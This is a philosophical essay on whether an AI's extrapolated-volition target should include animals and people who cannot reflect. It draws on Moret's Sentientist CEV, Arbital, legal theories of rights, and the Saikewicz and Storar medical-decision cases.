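Some people doubt that extrapolation reveals what someone wants, even when that someone is human. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to kill game and become chief, with a mathematician studying abstract patterns. With a different upbringing, the hunter might have become the mathematician. According to the post, this doesn't mean he really wants to do mathematics, because knowledge and intelligence replace people's values instead of revealing them.

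A reader replied that the extrapolated self doesn't have to want what the present self wants. It only has to say what the present self should want, just as people recommend films they have no desire to see again. This is a good reply on the hunter's behalf. The reflective hen could likewise recommend dust baths even if she no longer enjoyed them. But she would need to know what is good for ordinary hens, and anyone else who knew this could make the same recommendation.

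Another reader proposed thinking about dogs instead of hunters. He thought a dog utopia would be easy to design, and that people could even remove the dogs' concern with dominance and make them immortal and intelligent enough to produce art. He admitted that this was a human idea of a good future, applied lazily to dogs, and that it ignored what dogs want, which he took to be leading the pack and eating raw meat forever. Still, he thought the dogs probably wouldn't complain afterward. Someone warned him not to confuse what a dog wouldn't complain about with what it would willingly choose. The warning seems right, since the more intelligent dogs who could complain would be different from the original dogs.

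The discussion then turned to whether it makes sense to ask about a dog's CEV at all. One participant pointed out that dogs have no wishes about how anyone should extrapolate them. He concluded that asking for a dog's CEV was like asking for the GDP per capita of the Klein four-group, an algebraic structure with no economy. The reply was that we can extrapolate a very simple creature, but the extrapolation will be short. A roundworm's goals hardly change, so we will end up roughly where we started.

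Each side is right about part of the formula. The question does seem malformed if every phrase has to apply, because dogs have no wishes about their own wishes. But we can drop the phrases about such wishes and still ask which feeder the hen would choose if she had seen the grain, and that question has an answer. Calling the answer her CEV would be misleading, but it is still information about what she wants.

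But we can't always learn what would be good for her from a short extrapolation. If she were a chicken bred for meat, knowing exactly where the food was would only help her overeat, and she couldn't understand the danger. Another participant observed that small fish choose sensibly in their natural surroundings but kill themselves in many ways in a tank. An animal's wants are a better guide to its welfare in the conditions its ancestors lived in than on a farm, and we have no reason to expect a powerful AI to preserve those conditions.

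### Extrapolating every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret (2023) instead proposes adding the missing capacities and extrapolating everyone. An AI aiming at his Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV) would do what all present and future sentient beings would agree that they want if they had much longer to think about it in better circumstances. It would build a detailed model of each mind and apply the improvements to the model, leaving the animal itself unchanged. If this is possible in principle for human minds, Moret sees no reason why it would be impossible for simpler ones. He would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

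Moret begins with two variations on CEV. One extrapolates only men, and the other extrapolates only the chief executive of the laboratory that first builds a superintelligent AI. After enough thought, men might want to give women's interests equal weight, and the chief executive might want to do the same for everyone else. But they might not, and Moret thinks this risk makes both proposals clearly worse than ordinary CEV, which takes the same kind of risk with animals.

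He thinks the risk is greater for animals. People tend to care more about those close and similar to them, and they already inflict enormous suffering on farm animals for taste. If men had treated women as people treat farm animals, he says, we would trust an AI that extrapolated only men's volition even less than we do now.

The comparison shows that leaving a being's welfare entirely to others is dangerous. But there is a further objection to extrapolating only men's volition. Even if someone could guarantee that men, after reflection, would give women's interests exactly the weight they deserve, women could still complain that nobody had asked them. A similar guarantee for hens would remove most, and perhaps all, of the worry about leaving them out. The comparison therefore gives us a strong reason to protect hens' interests, but much less reason to extrapolate their volition.

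Moret's other main argument concerns *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on a scale vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. An AI that followed only human volitions might allow several things that could lead to this:

- People might spread wildlife to other planets, deliberately or on badly cleaned spacecraft, and many of the resulting animals might lead miserable lives.
- The AI might run programs that were themselves sentient, because the capacity to suffer is useful in controlling behavior, as it was in evolution.
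- Researchers might simulate natural environments or human history in enough detail that the simulated animals could suffer.
- Some people might create suffering minds for entertainment, or out of sadism.

He also explains why the victims would more likely be animals or digital minds than biological humans. Digital minds take few resources to copy. A population of suffering wild animals can sustain itself without supervision, whereas suffering people would try to take control of their situation, improve it or stop having children. People can also say that they are suffering, while it may be hard to tell whether an unfamiliar mind suffers.

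The earlier essay *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, asks whether we can trust extrapolated humans to prevent the suffering of wild animals and sentient simulations. In an update, someone identified as Brian says he is still apprehensive about the conclusions a CEV might reach. But by 2013–2014 he had become more sympathetic to the proposal's spirit, because cooperation means accepting less than everything one wants.

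According to Arbital, a caring minority should be enough to protect animals, since few others would gain much from hurting them. This reasoning is plausible for sadism but less so for settling new planets or running detailed simulations, which many people might want very much and which could cause suffering as a side effect. Moret does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, but argues that even a small chance of something so bad matters a great deal.

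### Who decides which beings will exist?

SCEV includes future beings, and Moret recognizes that this could go badly wrong. If the AI tried to satisfy the volitions of everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create so many digital minds with very simple, easily satisfied wishes that those wishes would outweigh everyone else's.

Moret's rule is that the AI always acts on the volitions of the beings that exist at the time. If its action brings new beings into existence, their volitions count from then on. The existing beings therefore decide which beings will join them. According to Moret, they would understand this and would have the sense not to let a mass of easily pleased minds take over.

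The rule removes the AI's own incentive to create such minds, but it may give everybody else one. Suppose a group wants to turn most of the Earth into forest, and most other beings disagree. If the group understands the rule, it has a reason to favor creating many beings that love forests, because each of them will count once it exists. The majority could refuse, but a group with enough influence over what gets created could use that influence to gain more. Groups would notice this opportunity sooner if their volitions were better informed.

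This rule also gives animals no influence until they exist. If people's volitions led the AI to create a world of suffering animals, Moret says the AI would almost certainly act to stop the suffering once the animals existed. It would be better still to count their likely suffering beforehand, which an AI could do without extrapolating anyone's volition.

### Where interests become volitions

Moret's stated aim is for the AI to take animals' *interests* into account directly, but his definition of SCEV concerns their *volitions*. He connects the two by claiming that all sentient beings "have goals by the mere fact of being sentient". At the very least, he says, they want good experiences and want to be free of bad ones. He counts these goals as part of their volitions and says that we could and should extrapolate them.

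The claim about goals is reasonable if we understand it loosely. A hen with a broken leg wants the pain to stop in some sense, even if she never thinks of it as a goal. That is a present want, and perhaps a short-distance volition. Moret still has to show that what a far more reflective version of her would want is also *her* volition.

He argues that people can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either. The improvements would give both people and animals abilities they lack, so he sees no reason to treat them differently. This is a good reply to anyone who excludes animals only because they aren't clever enough. But a person has already begun the activity that the extrapolation continues. The woman who has given up smoking already asks whether she should act on her craving, and she can say which changes in herself she would consider improvements. More time and knowledge would help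 her answer her question. A hen has never asked such a question, and nothing about her indicates which changes would be improvements by her own standards.

The difference may be one of degree, since some people reflect very little and some animals may reflect a bit. If a chimpanzee could sometimes question its own impulses, extrapolation might have something to start from. But Moret's claim covers every sentient being, including those that can't question their impulses at all.

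In discussing weird preferences, he says that we currently have no idea what extrapolated squirrels would want. Yet he is confident that the extrapolated victims of an s-risk would be overwhelmingly opposed to their suffering, because freedom from extreme suffering is probably the strongest desire a sentient being can have. An actual squirrel struggles to escape pain, but reflection changes what some people want, and religious ascetics have accepted severe pain for something they valued more. If squirrels' reflective preferences are so unpredictable, we can't be sure that extrapolated squirrels wouldn't accept it too.

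Most people will feel that the AI should protect the squirrel anyway. Even if the squirrel's extrapolated preferences put some strange project above its own comfort, we wouldn't conclude that it was all right to hurt the squirrel. This suggests that we protect it because of its interest in not suffering, which doesn't depend on those preferences. We learn little from extrapolated preferences that favor the squirrel's safety and comfort, and it is hard to see why we should follow ones that don't.

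Moret could answer that a model might help us in less obvious cases. Suppose a hen has to choose between a warm, crowded barn and a cold yard with room to move. We might learn how bad the cold is for her from a model that had a hen's feelings and could also compare them. That would be very useful if the added intelligence didn't change the feelings too much. But we could use the model as evidence about what is good for the hen without giving its wishes a share in deciding the future.

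### Predators, voters and the problem of identity

Moret considers the objection that SCEV would include predators, whose violent goals might then influence the AI. He answers that it would also include their prey, that chickens want not to suffer more strongly than foxes want to kill them, and that an s-risk would have vast numbers of victims. He accepts that including predators carries some danger, but thinks it far smaller than the danger of leaving the victims out. This is convincing as a comparison of what each side has at stake, but it uses the desires that foxes and chickens have now. We can't tell what either would want after extensive reflection, so his answer relies on their interests much more than on their extrapolated volitions.

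Another objection is that SCEV would be undemocratic, because most people probably wouldn't vote for it. Moret replies that this assumes only humans have a claim to representation. He appeals to the democratic principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to have them considered. He adds that if people many years ago had chosen whom to include, they would probably have left out many powerless humans, and we would now wish they had considered the moral reasons instead of following popular opinion.

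This is a good answer to someone who thinks a majority can settle whether animals matter. But people can represent an individual's interests without treating them as a voter. Parents and governments do this for small children, who are affected by nearly all decisions. So the principle gives hens a claim to have their interests considered, which is less than a claim to have their wishes extrapolated.

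Moret also responds to Roman Yampolskiy, who has argued that CEV would in effect replace people with enhanced versions designed by an AI. Moret again points out that only the models change. If the AI did later enhance real people or animals, it could do so without destroying their identity. Drawing on Nick Bostrom's work, he says that a person might survive radical enhancement if it happened gradually, if it preserved her memories, basic desires and relationships, and if she chose each step freely and competently. Animals can't make such choices, so he suggests requiring instead that the process not undermine their control over their lives.

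This may be enough to show that the hen would survive, but it doesn't show that an enhanced hen, or a model of one, represents her as she is now. In the human case, the later wishes are the woman's own partly because she chose the path that led to them, and the replacement condition doesn't include that choice.

### Moret's own doubts

Moret claims only that there are strong reasons for SCEV, which other considerations may outweigh. One is that narrowly missing a good target may be worse than aiming at a modest one. An AI that cared about digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and fail to notice that some were suffering, a catastrophe that an AI with no interest in digital minds might avoid. Worse still, a reversed sign in the program could lead the AI to maximize the opposite of what all sentient beings want.

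If some of the people who control the AI strongly prefer ordinary CEV, trying to impose SCEV could also provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off than before. He therefore thinks it is unclear whether anyone should try to implement SCEV in practice.

These doubts apply to any plan for giving animals direct consideration, including one based on interests. A badly designed AI could misjudge a hen's interests as easily as her volition, and the same people might object to both plans. But extrapolating hens adds a source of error, because nobody knows what a reflective hen's wishes should look like. If an AI describing hens' interests reported that they wanted less food and more pain, we would suspect a mistake. If it were describing their extrapolated volitions, we would find it harder to tell whether the result was a mistake or one of the weird preferences we had agreed to accept.

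### The case for including only humans

Arbital's page on CEV gives three main reasons for not including all mammals from the start. One is that we could be wrong about whether mammals matter morally. If people would decide after long reflection that mammals should have a say, people's extrapolated volitions can give mammals one. Otherwise, according to the page, including mammals wasn't right, and doing so from the start would risk making the error permanent.

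Moret replies that uncertainty is instead a reason to include a being. If it might be able to suffer, ignoring it risks harming it, whereas including it seems safer. His reply supports taking a being's suffering into account, but not giving it a say in the future. An AI can avoid hurting a hen, in case she can feel it, without letting a model of her vote on what happens to everyone else.

Arbital's conclusion about what is right is also open to question, because it relies on a theory that identifies what is right with what people would want after enough knowledge and reflection. For Feinberg and Korsgaard, a hen's pain matters because of what it does to her. Someone who agrees with either of them could believe that even well-informed people might not care about her pain, and that those people would be wrong.

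A second reason is that animals' extrapolated preferences could be very strange. In a scenario on Arbital, animals outvote humans and choose a world in which they become godlike emperors ruling over other, suffering animals. Moret would answer that the suffering animals would object, and given their present desires, they certainly would. But handing part of the future to preferences that nobody can predict is still a serious risk, and animals have not asked anyone to take it.

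The last reason for leaving animals out is political. Not everyone cares about animals, so programmers who included them would be favoring some people's values over others'. Under Arbital's proposal, people who care about animals could use their own share of influence to protect them. "Everyone alive gets an extrapolated vote" is meant to be a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without long negotiations. Animals aren't funding the project or permitting it, and they won't get angry if it leaves them out.

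Arbital admits that the first two reasons would also justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI. The builders could also be wrong to include everyone else, whose extrapolated wishes might include something horrible, and they could care about other people without giving them a vote. So the case for including all humans but no animals depends on the political reason.

A reader commenting on the page questions that political reason. He lists other rules that people might propose, such as counting all humans who have ever lived or giving more weight to those who already have more influence, and doubts that any of them stands out enough to prevent an argument. He adds that if the aim is to avoid conflict, it would seem natural to give powerful people enough influence to keep them cooperating, whereas an equal vote would greatly reduce their share. The political reason may therefore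 fail to protect powerless people, let alone animals.

### Infants and people who will never reflect

Arbital includes powerless people all the same. Its examples are very young children, tribes that have had no contact with the outside world, and people whose bodies have been frozen in the hope of reviving them. It gives four reasons:

1. Ignoring the wishes of powerless living people would be "jerkish", more so than ignoring those of the dead.
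2. These people will be present in the future that the AI shapes.
3. Their relatives might take offense if the AI left them out.
4. Including every living human keeps the boundary simple.

The first two reasons also seem to apply to hens. A hen is alive and has simple wishes, and she or her descendants may live in that future. A weaker version of the third applies too, since many dog owners would be offended if an AI ignored their dogs. Only the fourth clearly favors humans, and Moret points out that simplicity can't be the deciding reason, because extrapolating one person would be simpler still.

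A member of an uncontacted tribe presents no special difficulty, because he can reflect as well as anyone and lacks only information. An infant is harder. In 2004, Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating infants, or people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, separately from everyone else. Their volitions might lack the moral and social complexity to want what the rest of us would call rescue. He feared that an AI following an infant's volition too literally might turn it into a "super-infant" that never became a human adult. He proposed letting the extrapolated volitions of humanity as a whole decide, perhaps by requiring a six-year-old to grow up before choosing what to become.

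That is a sensible way to protect a child, but the protection comes from other people's volitions. The infant's own contribution is unclear. If we extrapolate its present mind, we get the result that Yudkowsky feared. If we extrapolate the adult it would grow into, we at least have a path to follow, though the path depends on how people raise the child. The same baby might grow up to want quite different futures depending on whether it was raised by fishermen in Norway or bankers in Singapore. Still, human development gives us a much better idea of what to look for than we have with a hen.

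A woman who has had a profound intellectual disability from birth will never be able to ask which of her desires she should act on, so we can't rely on ordinary development to extrapolate her volition. An AI could instead model her with the abilities most adults have. Korsgaard holds that such a person is still a rational being, though one who can't function as such. If that's right, the AI has some reason to choose those abilities over others. It would have no similar reason to choose particular abilities for a hen, who isn't missing anything hens normally have.

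But the model might want to live in a big city and study law. Those wishes shouldn't guide how this woman lives, and they don't show that she would be better off among crowds. The model also couldn't explain its reasons to her. In Yudkowsky's terms, its wishes would be at a long distance from her, as the reflective hen's are from the hen. Someone with dementia is different because she once held considered wishes of her own, and an extrapolation could begin from those.

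If the base is simply a political boundary around all living humans, including the woman with the disability is consistent. She has a place because she is human, and the rule is easy for people to agree on. But this doesn't show that she has the sort of volition CEV needs, and the political argument gives no reason to care about her if the powerful could agree just as easily on a rule that left her out. Arbital's case for including her therefore has to rest on the moral reason that it is wrong to ignore powerless people. Anyone who relies on that reason has to explain why ignoring a hen is acceptable, and the hen's inability to reflect can't be the explanation.

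None of this shows that the woman and the hen should receive the same treatment or count equally. People may owe her much that they don't owe a hen, including care as a daughter, a sister and a fellow citizen. But the AI wouldn't learn to keep the water warm and the crowds away by counting her as one more volition. It would have to learn that from how she lives and from the people who know her. So even a version of CEV limited to humans needs a way to act on interests where there is no considered wish to follow.

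## How do trustees and courts decide for someone who has never had a will?

Trustees manage money for beneficiaries who don't know what money is, and judges decide whether doctors should treat patients who have never been able to make a medical decision. Both already rely on the person's interests where they would normally rely on the person's considered wishes, and lawyers have long argued about how they should do this.

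### The mouthpiece and the expert

Feinberg holds that an animal can have a representative because some agents don't need instructions. At one extreme, a mouthpiece only passes on what his principal, the person he represents, has told him to say. At the other, an expert such as a trustee or a ghost-writer makes his own decisions within some area, and those decisions bind the principal.

But Feinberg admits that even an expert's client can usually do several things that no dog or cat could do:

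- hire the agent, under an agreement that limits his authority
- give him new directions
- approve or reject what he does
- cancel the arrangement
- waive a right, or release someone from a duty, and tell the agent to act accordingly

Feinberg answers that these powers are typical of representation but not essential to it. Some legal rules impose an attorney on a defendant who doesn't want one. Small children and adults with severe mental disabilities have trustees and attorneys even though they can't consent to them. Letting someone bind a principal who knows nothing about it can be coherent even if it is unwise. If it is unwise, nobody should speak for animals in a legally binding way either.

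The children are a better example than the reluctant defendant, who can at least complain about his lawyer, and they are enough to answer the charge of incoherence. But a client without a will also lacks the powers that protect other clients from their agents, so it needs someone to check the decisions as well as someone to make them. A woman whose accountant loses her savings can dismiss him, but a dog won't notice if its trustee embezzles its inheritance. When Feinberg imagines this happening, he has to bring in a second person to press the dog's claim against the trustee.

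### Rights that the holder can't waive

Legal theorists have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether rights are interests that the law protects or choices that it respects (Nino 1992, *Rights*). The disagreement matters here because an animal, like a baby, has interests to protect but can't choose to waive a right.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended what is now called the will theory, the view that rights protect choices. According to *7 Two Theories of Rights* (Wenar, 2020), will theorists regard a right-holder as "a small scale sovereign", Hart's phrase for someone who controls another person's duty. Suppose Ben promises Anna that he will look after her mother. The mother benefits, but Anna can release Ben from the promise, so Hart would say that the right is Anna's. According to Pomona College's notes on his 1955 essay, he used this sort of case to show that benefiting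 from a duty doesn't give someone a right. He thought people had duties not to mistreat babies and animals, but that saying babies and animals had rights added nothing, because they control nobody's duties.

According to Joseph Raz's interest theory, someone has a right when some aspect of their well-being is a strong enough reason to place others under a duty. A baby's interest in being fed is a strong enough reason for its parents to have a duty to feed it, even though the baby can't release them from that duty. Raz's definition applies only to beings capable of having rights, and whether an individual is capable depends on whether its well-being matters in itself. So someone could accept the definition and still deny that dogs have rights, but not on the grounds that dogs can't waive a duty.

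Neil MacCormick used children to test the two theories in a 1976 essay, reprinted in Nino's collection. A young child can't waive her claim to care, and the law doesn't let her parents waive it for her. On the will theory, she seems to have no right to care because the law protects her too firmly for anyone to waive the protection. MacCormick thought it more sensible to reject the will theory than to deny the child's right.

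Hart later accepted that a child's representative can exercise legal powers that belong to the child. He said they belong to the child for two reasons: what the representative may do depends on what the child could have done if legally competent, and the child takes over the powers on growing up, without anyone having to transfer them. The second reason doesn't apply to a dog or to an adult with a profound and permanent intellectual disability, because neither will ever take over the powers. Only the first reason is left, and under it the representative must work out what a competent version of the client could have done.

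On both theories, people have duties to look after the dog, but the theories differ on the trustee's role. If a right is a kind of control, the trustee seems to be the real right-holder, because the trustee can enforce or waive the dog's claims. If the right rests on the dog's interest, the trustee may give up a claim only when doing so is good for the dog, for instance by settling a lawsuit that would otherwise use up the money for its food.

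### What would he choose, or what is good for him?

Courts use two main standards to decide for someone who can't. Under **substituted judgment**, they try to choose what the person would choose, and under **best interests**, what would be good for the person.

Substituted judgment makes most sense for someone who once made decisions. Brother Joseph Fox, for example, had belonged to a Catholic religious order for more than sixty-six years when an operation in 1979 left him permanently unconscious on a respirator. He had said while discussing a similar case that he would want none of this "extraordinary business", and repeated this two months before he went into the hospital. New York's highest court allowed his order to have the respirator removed because these statements showed what he would have wanted.

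Courts first used the doctrine in decisions about money. In 1816 an English court considered what a man who couldn't manage his affairs would have done himself, and on that basis allowed a gift from his estate to someone he had no duty to support. In 1969 a Kentucky court used the doctrine to let surgeons take a kidney from a man who couldn't consent and give it to his brother. The court reasoned that the transplant would benefit both men and that the donor would presumably have agreed.

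A guardian who goes by what a person would have chosen can make gifts that don't serve that person's interests. If a woman gave to her nephew every Christmas before she developed dementia, her guardian can respect her by continuing the gifts, even though they no longer do her any good. If she had never been able to understand a gift, her guardian would have no such reason to give her money away. The Kentucky court found that the donor would benefit too, and its reasoning would be alarming without that finding.

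### Joseph Saikewicz

In April 1976 doctors in Massachusetts diagnosed Joseph Saikewicz with a form of leukemia that is always fatal. He was sixty-seven, strong and otherwise healthy. He had a profound intellectual disability and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He made his wishes known by gestures and grunts, and couldn't answer when people asked whether he was in pain. Officials found two sisters, who preferred not to become involved.

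Chemotherapy would have given Saikewicz a 30 to 40 percent chance of remission, probably lasting between two and thirteen months. It would have made him much sicker at first. He might have needed drugs through a drip for twelve or twenty-four hours a day, for up to five days at a time, and doctors expected to have to restrain him. Without treatment he would probably die within weeks or months, with little pain. Most patients who can choose accept the treatment. The guardian ad litem, appointed by the court to represent him in this case, recommended against treatment, and the judge agreed. The state's highest court upheld the decision in July. Saikewicz died of pneumonia in September, without pain or discomfort.

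The court gave its reasons the following year in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*. Justice Liacos (1977) argues that competent adults may decline this sort of treatment, so forcing it on everyone who can't decline it would treat them as worth less than competent adults. Somebody therefore has to exercise Saikewicz's right for him. Liacos says the decision should be the one the patient would make "if that person were competent, but taking into account the present and future incompetency".

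The second half of that formula matters a great deal because people who choose chemotherapy understand why it hurts and hope to benefit from it, while Saikewicz would have felt the pain without that hope. Liacos asks what most people would choose if they knew only that something painful was going to happen to them in a strange place, that they might be tied down, and that they could not understand the benefits.

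This is a good and sympathetic question, but it is about what the treatment would be like for Saikewicz. The imaginary competent man only has to agree with the answer. The reasons against treatment were Saikewicz's age, the side effects, the low chance of remission, the certainty of immediate suffering, his inability to cooperate, and what the trial judge called "the quality of life possible for him". Liacos firmly rejects the idea that a disabled person's life is worth less, and takes the judge's phrase to mean the pain and confusion that the drugs would cause. All of these reasons concern what would be good or bad for Saikewicz himself. The guardian ad litem had made the same recommendation in terms of Saikewicz's best interests.

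Critics therefore say that the court invented a choice for a man who had never been able to make one. In a footnote, Liacos quotes a warning about this from the law professor John Robertson, who favored substituted judgment but said that it doesn't permit attributing to a person preferences he never had. Where we don't know someone's preferences, Robertson says, we should go by what a reasonable person in his situation would prefer. If the patient somehow became competent, he could then agree that others had treated him fairly. That seems right, but treating him fairly doesn't make the decision his own.

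*Is 'substituted judgment' a valid legal concept?*, a law-journal article, raises the related objection that the doctrine distorts the legal principles it rests on, though the article often approves of the results. Harmon (1998), in *Fragments on the Deathwatch*, asks whether the real plaintiff in such cases is the patient or the relatives and friends who keep watch at the bedside. Substituted judgment treats the patient as the plaintiff. Officially treating the decision as his own makes it harder to ask whether the people who actually made it were tired, frightened or short of money.

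The language of choice can also make harsh treatment sound voluntary. *Matter of McKnight*, another Massachusetts case, mentions a settlement that a judge approved in 1987, allowing courts to authorize "aversive procedures", unpleasant treatments meant to stop unwanted behavior, on clients of a private institution "by way of substituted judgment". A judge who said the procedures were good for a client would have to defend that claim, but it is much harder to test the claim that the client would have agreed to them if he had been able to.

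Liacos preferred to speak of the patient's choice because several courts had held that a patient's best interests always required necessary treatment when his life was in danger. The idea of a right to refuse let the court avoid that conclusion. But he also says that judges can take a more flexible view of best interests when treatment can only delay death. On that view, the court could have reached the same result without imagining what the patient would have decided.

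Another defense is that the question may be worth asking even if it has no accurate answer. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* suggests that struggling with it together may be morally significant. Asking what this man would want at least stops people from thinking only about what patients in general need. Liacos says that the goal is to determine the "wants and needs of the individual involved", and he pays close attention to how disrupting Saikewicz's familiar surroundings would frighten him. But a judge applying a best-interests standard can and should also ask what would frighten him.

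Massachusetts kept the doctrine. In a case about psychiatric patients, Justice Abrams (1983) listed what a judge should consider: the patient's expressed preferences, his religious beliefs, the effect on his family, the likely side effects, and what will happen without treatment and with it. If the patient has never had religious beliefs or expressed a view about treatment, only the effect on his family and the factors that affect his welfare remain.

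### John Storar

New York's highest court considered a similar patient in 1981, in the same opinion that dealt with Brother Fox. John Storar was fifty-two and had a profound intellectual disability. He had lived in a state facility since he was five, and his mother, a widow of seventy-seven, visited him almost every day. He had incurable bladder cancer and was steadily losing blood, so he needed a transfusion every eight to fifteen days. His mother agreed to the transfusions for a few weeks and then asked the doctors to stop. The facility's director went to court to continue them.

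The experts expected Storar to live for about three to six months. After a transfusion he had more energy, and could feed himself, shower, go for walks and run. But he disliked the transfusions, and staff sedated him beforehand. His mother said she wanted him to be comfortable. She couldn't say whether he wanted to live, but she thought he would want the transfusions to stop, since he tried to avoid them. Two lower courts accepted her view.

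Judge Wachtler (1981), in *Eichner v. Dillon*, thought it unrealistic to ask what Storar would decide if he were competent, because he never had been. One of the experts had compared this to asking, "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Wachtler concluded that the law should treat Storar as an infant. Parents can choose between reasonable treatments for a child, but they can't refuse all treatment for a life-threatening condition. The transfusions would not cure Storar's cancer, but, like food, they would prevent a separate and earlier death, and they did not cause excessive pain. Storar had died by the time the court ruled that the facility should have been allowed to continue them.

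The remark about snow is fair, because imagining Storar with the understanding of an ordinary adult changes nearly everything that made the transfusions hard for him. But that doesn't make him an infant. He had fifty-two years of habits, a familiar nurse and a mother he saw almost daily, and he would never grow up to be grateful that he had been kept alive. The rule about parents also settles the matter very quickly, because it depends on whether a treatment will save or prolong life, and less on what the extra weeks will be like.

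Judge Jones, who dissented in Storar's case, paid more attention to this. According to the findings he relied on, staff had recently tied down Storar's arm to stop him pulling out the needle. He left his room less than he had before the transfusions began, and clots in his urine made it more painful to pass. If the transfusions stopped, he would suffer no additional pain. His mother knew his wants better than anyone, and Jones would have let her decision stand. He also thought courts were badly suited to such cases, partly because they are slow.

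Jones and the majority seem to disagree mostly about how Storar's remaining weeks were going, and an account of his hypothetical wishes would not settle that. His struggle with the needle shows that he hated it, but not that he had weighed it against another month of walks, because as far as anyone knew he couldn't. It is still good evidence of how hard the transfusions were on him, and his mother's long experience of him is valuable for the same reason.

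The two states' decisions conflict much less in their results than in their reasoning. Chemotherapy would have made Saikewicz very ill immediately, for a fairly small chance of some extra months. Transfusions gave Storar back some of what he enjoyed, with a burden that the majority thought moderate. Someone who asked only what was good for each man could agree with both courts, or with the Massachusetts court and Jones.

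New York later passed a law that lets guardians make such decisions for people with intellectual disabilities, based on those people's best interests and, if they can be discovered, their wishes. In *Matter of Stevens*, decided by Judge Glen (2007), a woman's mother and stepfather sought this authority along with guardianship.

The two courts also addressed the problem of the missing powers differently. Liacos wanted a judge to make the final decision, and thought the guardian ad litem should present every reasonable argument for prolonging the patient's life, so that someone would represent that side. *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), a guide to Massachusetts practice from the Committee for Public Counsel Services, says that outside emergencies only a court may authorize extraordinary treatment, after a full hearing at which the person is present. Jones would normally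 have left the matter to families and doctors. Families know more, but a client who can't dismiss his representative needs a hearing more than other people do.

### Will and preferences

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges the best-interests standard itself. Article 12 recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires safeguards that respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further and said that countries should help people make their own decisions instead of appointing others to decide for them. The committee also said that if, after real efforts, nobody can determine what an adult wants, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace a judgment about best interests. Some countries, including Canada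 and Australia, have declared that they understand the convention to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances.

The committee had good reason to distrust the older standard. People can easily mistake their own horror at a disability for a fact about the person who has it, and guardians, doctors and judges have approved sterilization and lifelong confinement as being for a disabled person's own good. The same fear arises at the end of life, where Cantor (2005) reports the right-to-life movement's concern that if surrogates may judge someone better off dead, people with developmental disabilities will be in grave danger.

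In the convention, "will" covers what a person conveys by a gesture, a smile or pulling away, rather than rational self-government, so Storar had a will in this sense. Unlike the Massachusetts court's approach, a best interpretation begins with the actual man and what he communicates, without first imagining him as competent.

Storar didn't want the needle, but he liked the walks that the transfusions made possible, and nothing he did showed how he would rank the two. Anyone interpreting these preferences has to consider how long he stayed upset and how much he enjoyed the days that followed, as would anyone judging his interests. On a question about which he had no attitude at all, such as which of two antibiotics to take, there seems to be nothing to interpret. A defender of the convention could say that he wanted to feel well and that the better antibiotic serves this wish. But if a person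 wills everything that makes him feel better, the standards of will and interests no longer differ on this question.

They still differ in practice. An interpreter has to spend time learning how someone communicates, and can't override a clear and lasting dislike just because most people would approve of the result. If a man is miserable in a clean, well-run residence and keeps trying to return to his untidy apartment, a guardian thinking of his best interests may be tempted to count only the cleanliness. A good account of interests would also count his misery, but the committee argues that guardians left to their own judgment have often failed to do so.

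### Comparing people with animals

Feinberg argues that since animals can have rights, people with mental disabilities can too, because they hardly ever compare unfavorably with the highest animals. He means this generously, and in 1974 many people in institutions badly needed someone to say that they could claim decent treatment. But the argument is strange because it seems to make these people's rights depend on whether animals can have rights.

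Disability scholars object to comparing people with severe cognitive disabilities to animals. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has such disabilities, says that philosophers who make these comparisons often know very little about the people they describe. A list of missing abilities leaves out her daughter's love of music and her affection for the people around her. Kittay also denies that a person's moral worth depends on such a list, because being someone's daughter and a member of a human community matters too. Licia Carlson has criticized philosophers for discussing people with intellectual disabilities mainly as "marginal cases", useful for testing theories about something else. People who confined or neglected disabled people often described them as animals, so a comparison that a philosopher finds harmless can repeat that insult.

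Some people who make these objections still want to discuss disability and animals together. Sunaura Taylor, a disabled writer who also campaigns for animals, thinks the same contempt for those who lack certain abilities harms both disabled people and animals. But she objects to arguments that treat the value of disabled people's lives as open to question in order to help animals.

Kittay's claim about relationships will not persuade everyone. If being someone's daughter gave a person moral worth, we would have to explain the worth of a person with no family. The other objections hold whether or not she is right. Making decisions for a hen does not require ranking the hen against Saikewicz or supposing that people owe them the same things.

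In all these cases, someone has to decide for an individual who has no considered view of the matter. The decision-maker can't settle it by asking what that individual would think if able to consider it, and has to find out what is good for the individual from whatever likes and dislikes the individual shows.

Even the form of trusteeship differs for animals in an important way, because no animal can tell a court what its trustee got wrong. People with intellectual disabilities who can speak for themselves have described what institutions and guardians did to them, and disabled people's campaigning did much to shape the convention. These accounts can help a court understand someone like Storar, who couldn't describe his own experience. Any correction on a hen's behalf has to come from human beings, many of whom have a conflict of interest because they want her eggs.

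## How could interests be entered and weighed in a target made of volitions?

A guardian usually decides for one client at a time, but an AI acting on the extrapolated wishes of billions of people would also have to decide how much a hen's interests count against those wishes. How the AI combines the wishes partly determines where her interests could enter the decision.

### What gives a wish its weight

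Yudkowsky calls agreement among extrapolated wishes *coherence*. It rises as more people actively want something and falls as more people actively oppose it, though muddled opposition lowers it less. It also rises when people support a wish with stronger emotion or more settled philosophy. The AI needs less coherence before acting to keep the world out of a narrow range of futures, such as those with a dam in a particular valley, than before steering the world into one.

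Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky began to worry that these rules would make it too hard for people to agree to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He came to see them as rules that people might later choose to live under, and that may or may not belong in the AI's starting procedure. They are still his most definite account of why one wish should count for more than another.

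The strength of a hen's interest depends on how much is at stake for her, which can differ from how strongly she wishes for something. She may struggle wildly in the hands of a vet who is doing her no harm, yet show no concern about weak bones that will break next month. An AI that judged her interests by her emotions would treat the vet as a greater danger than the weak bones.

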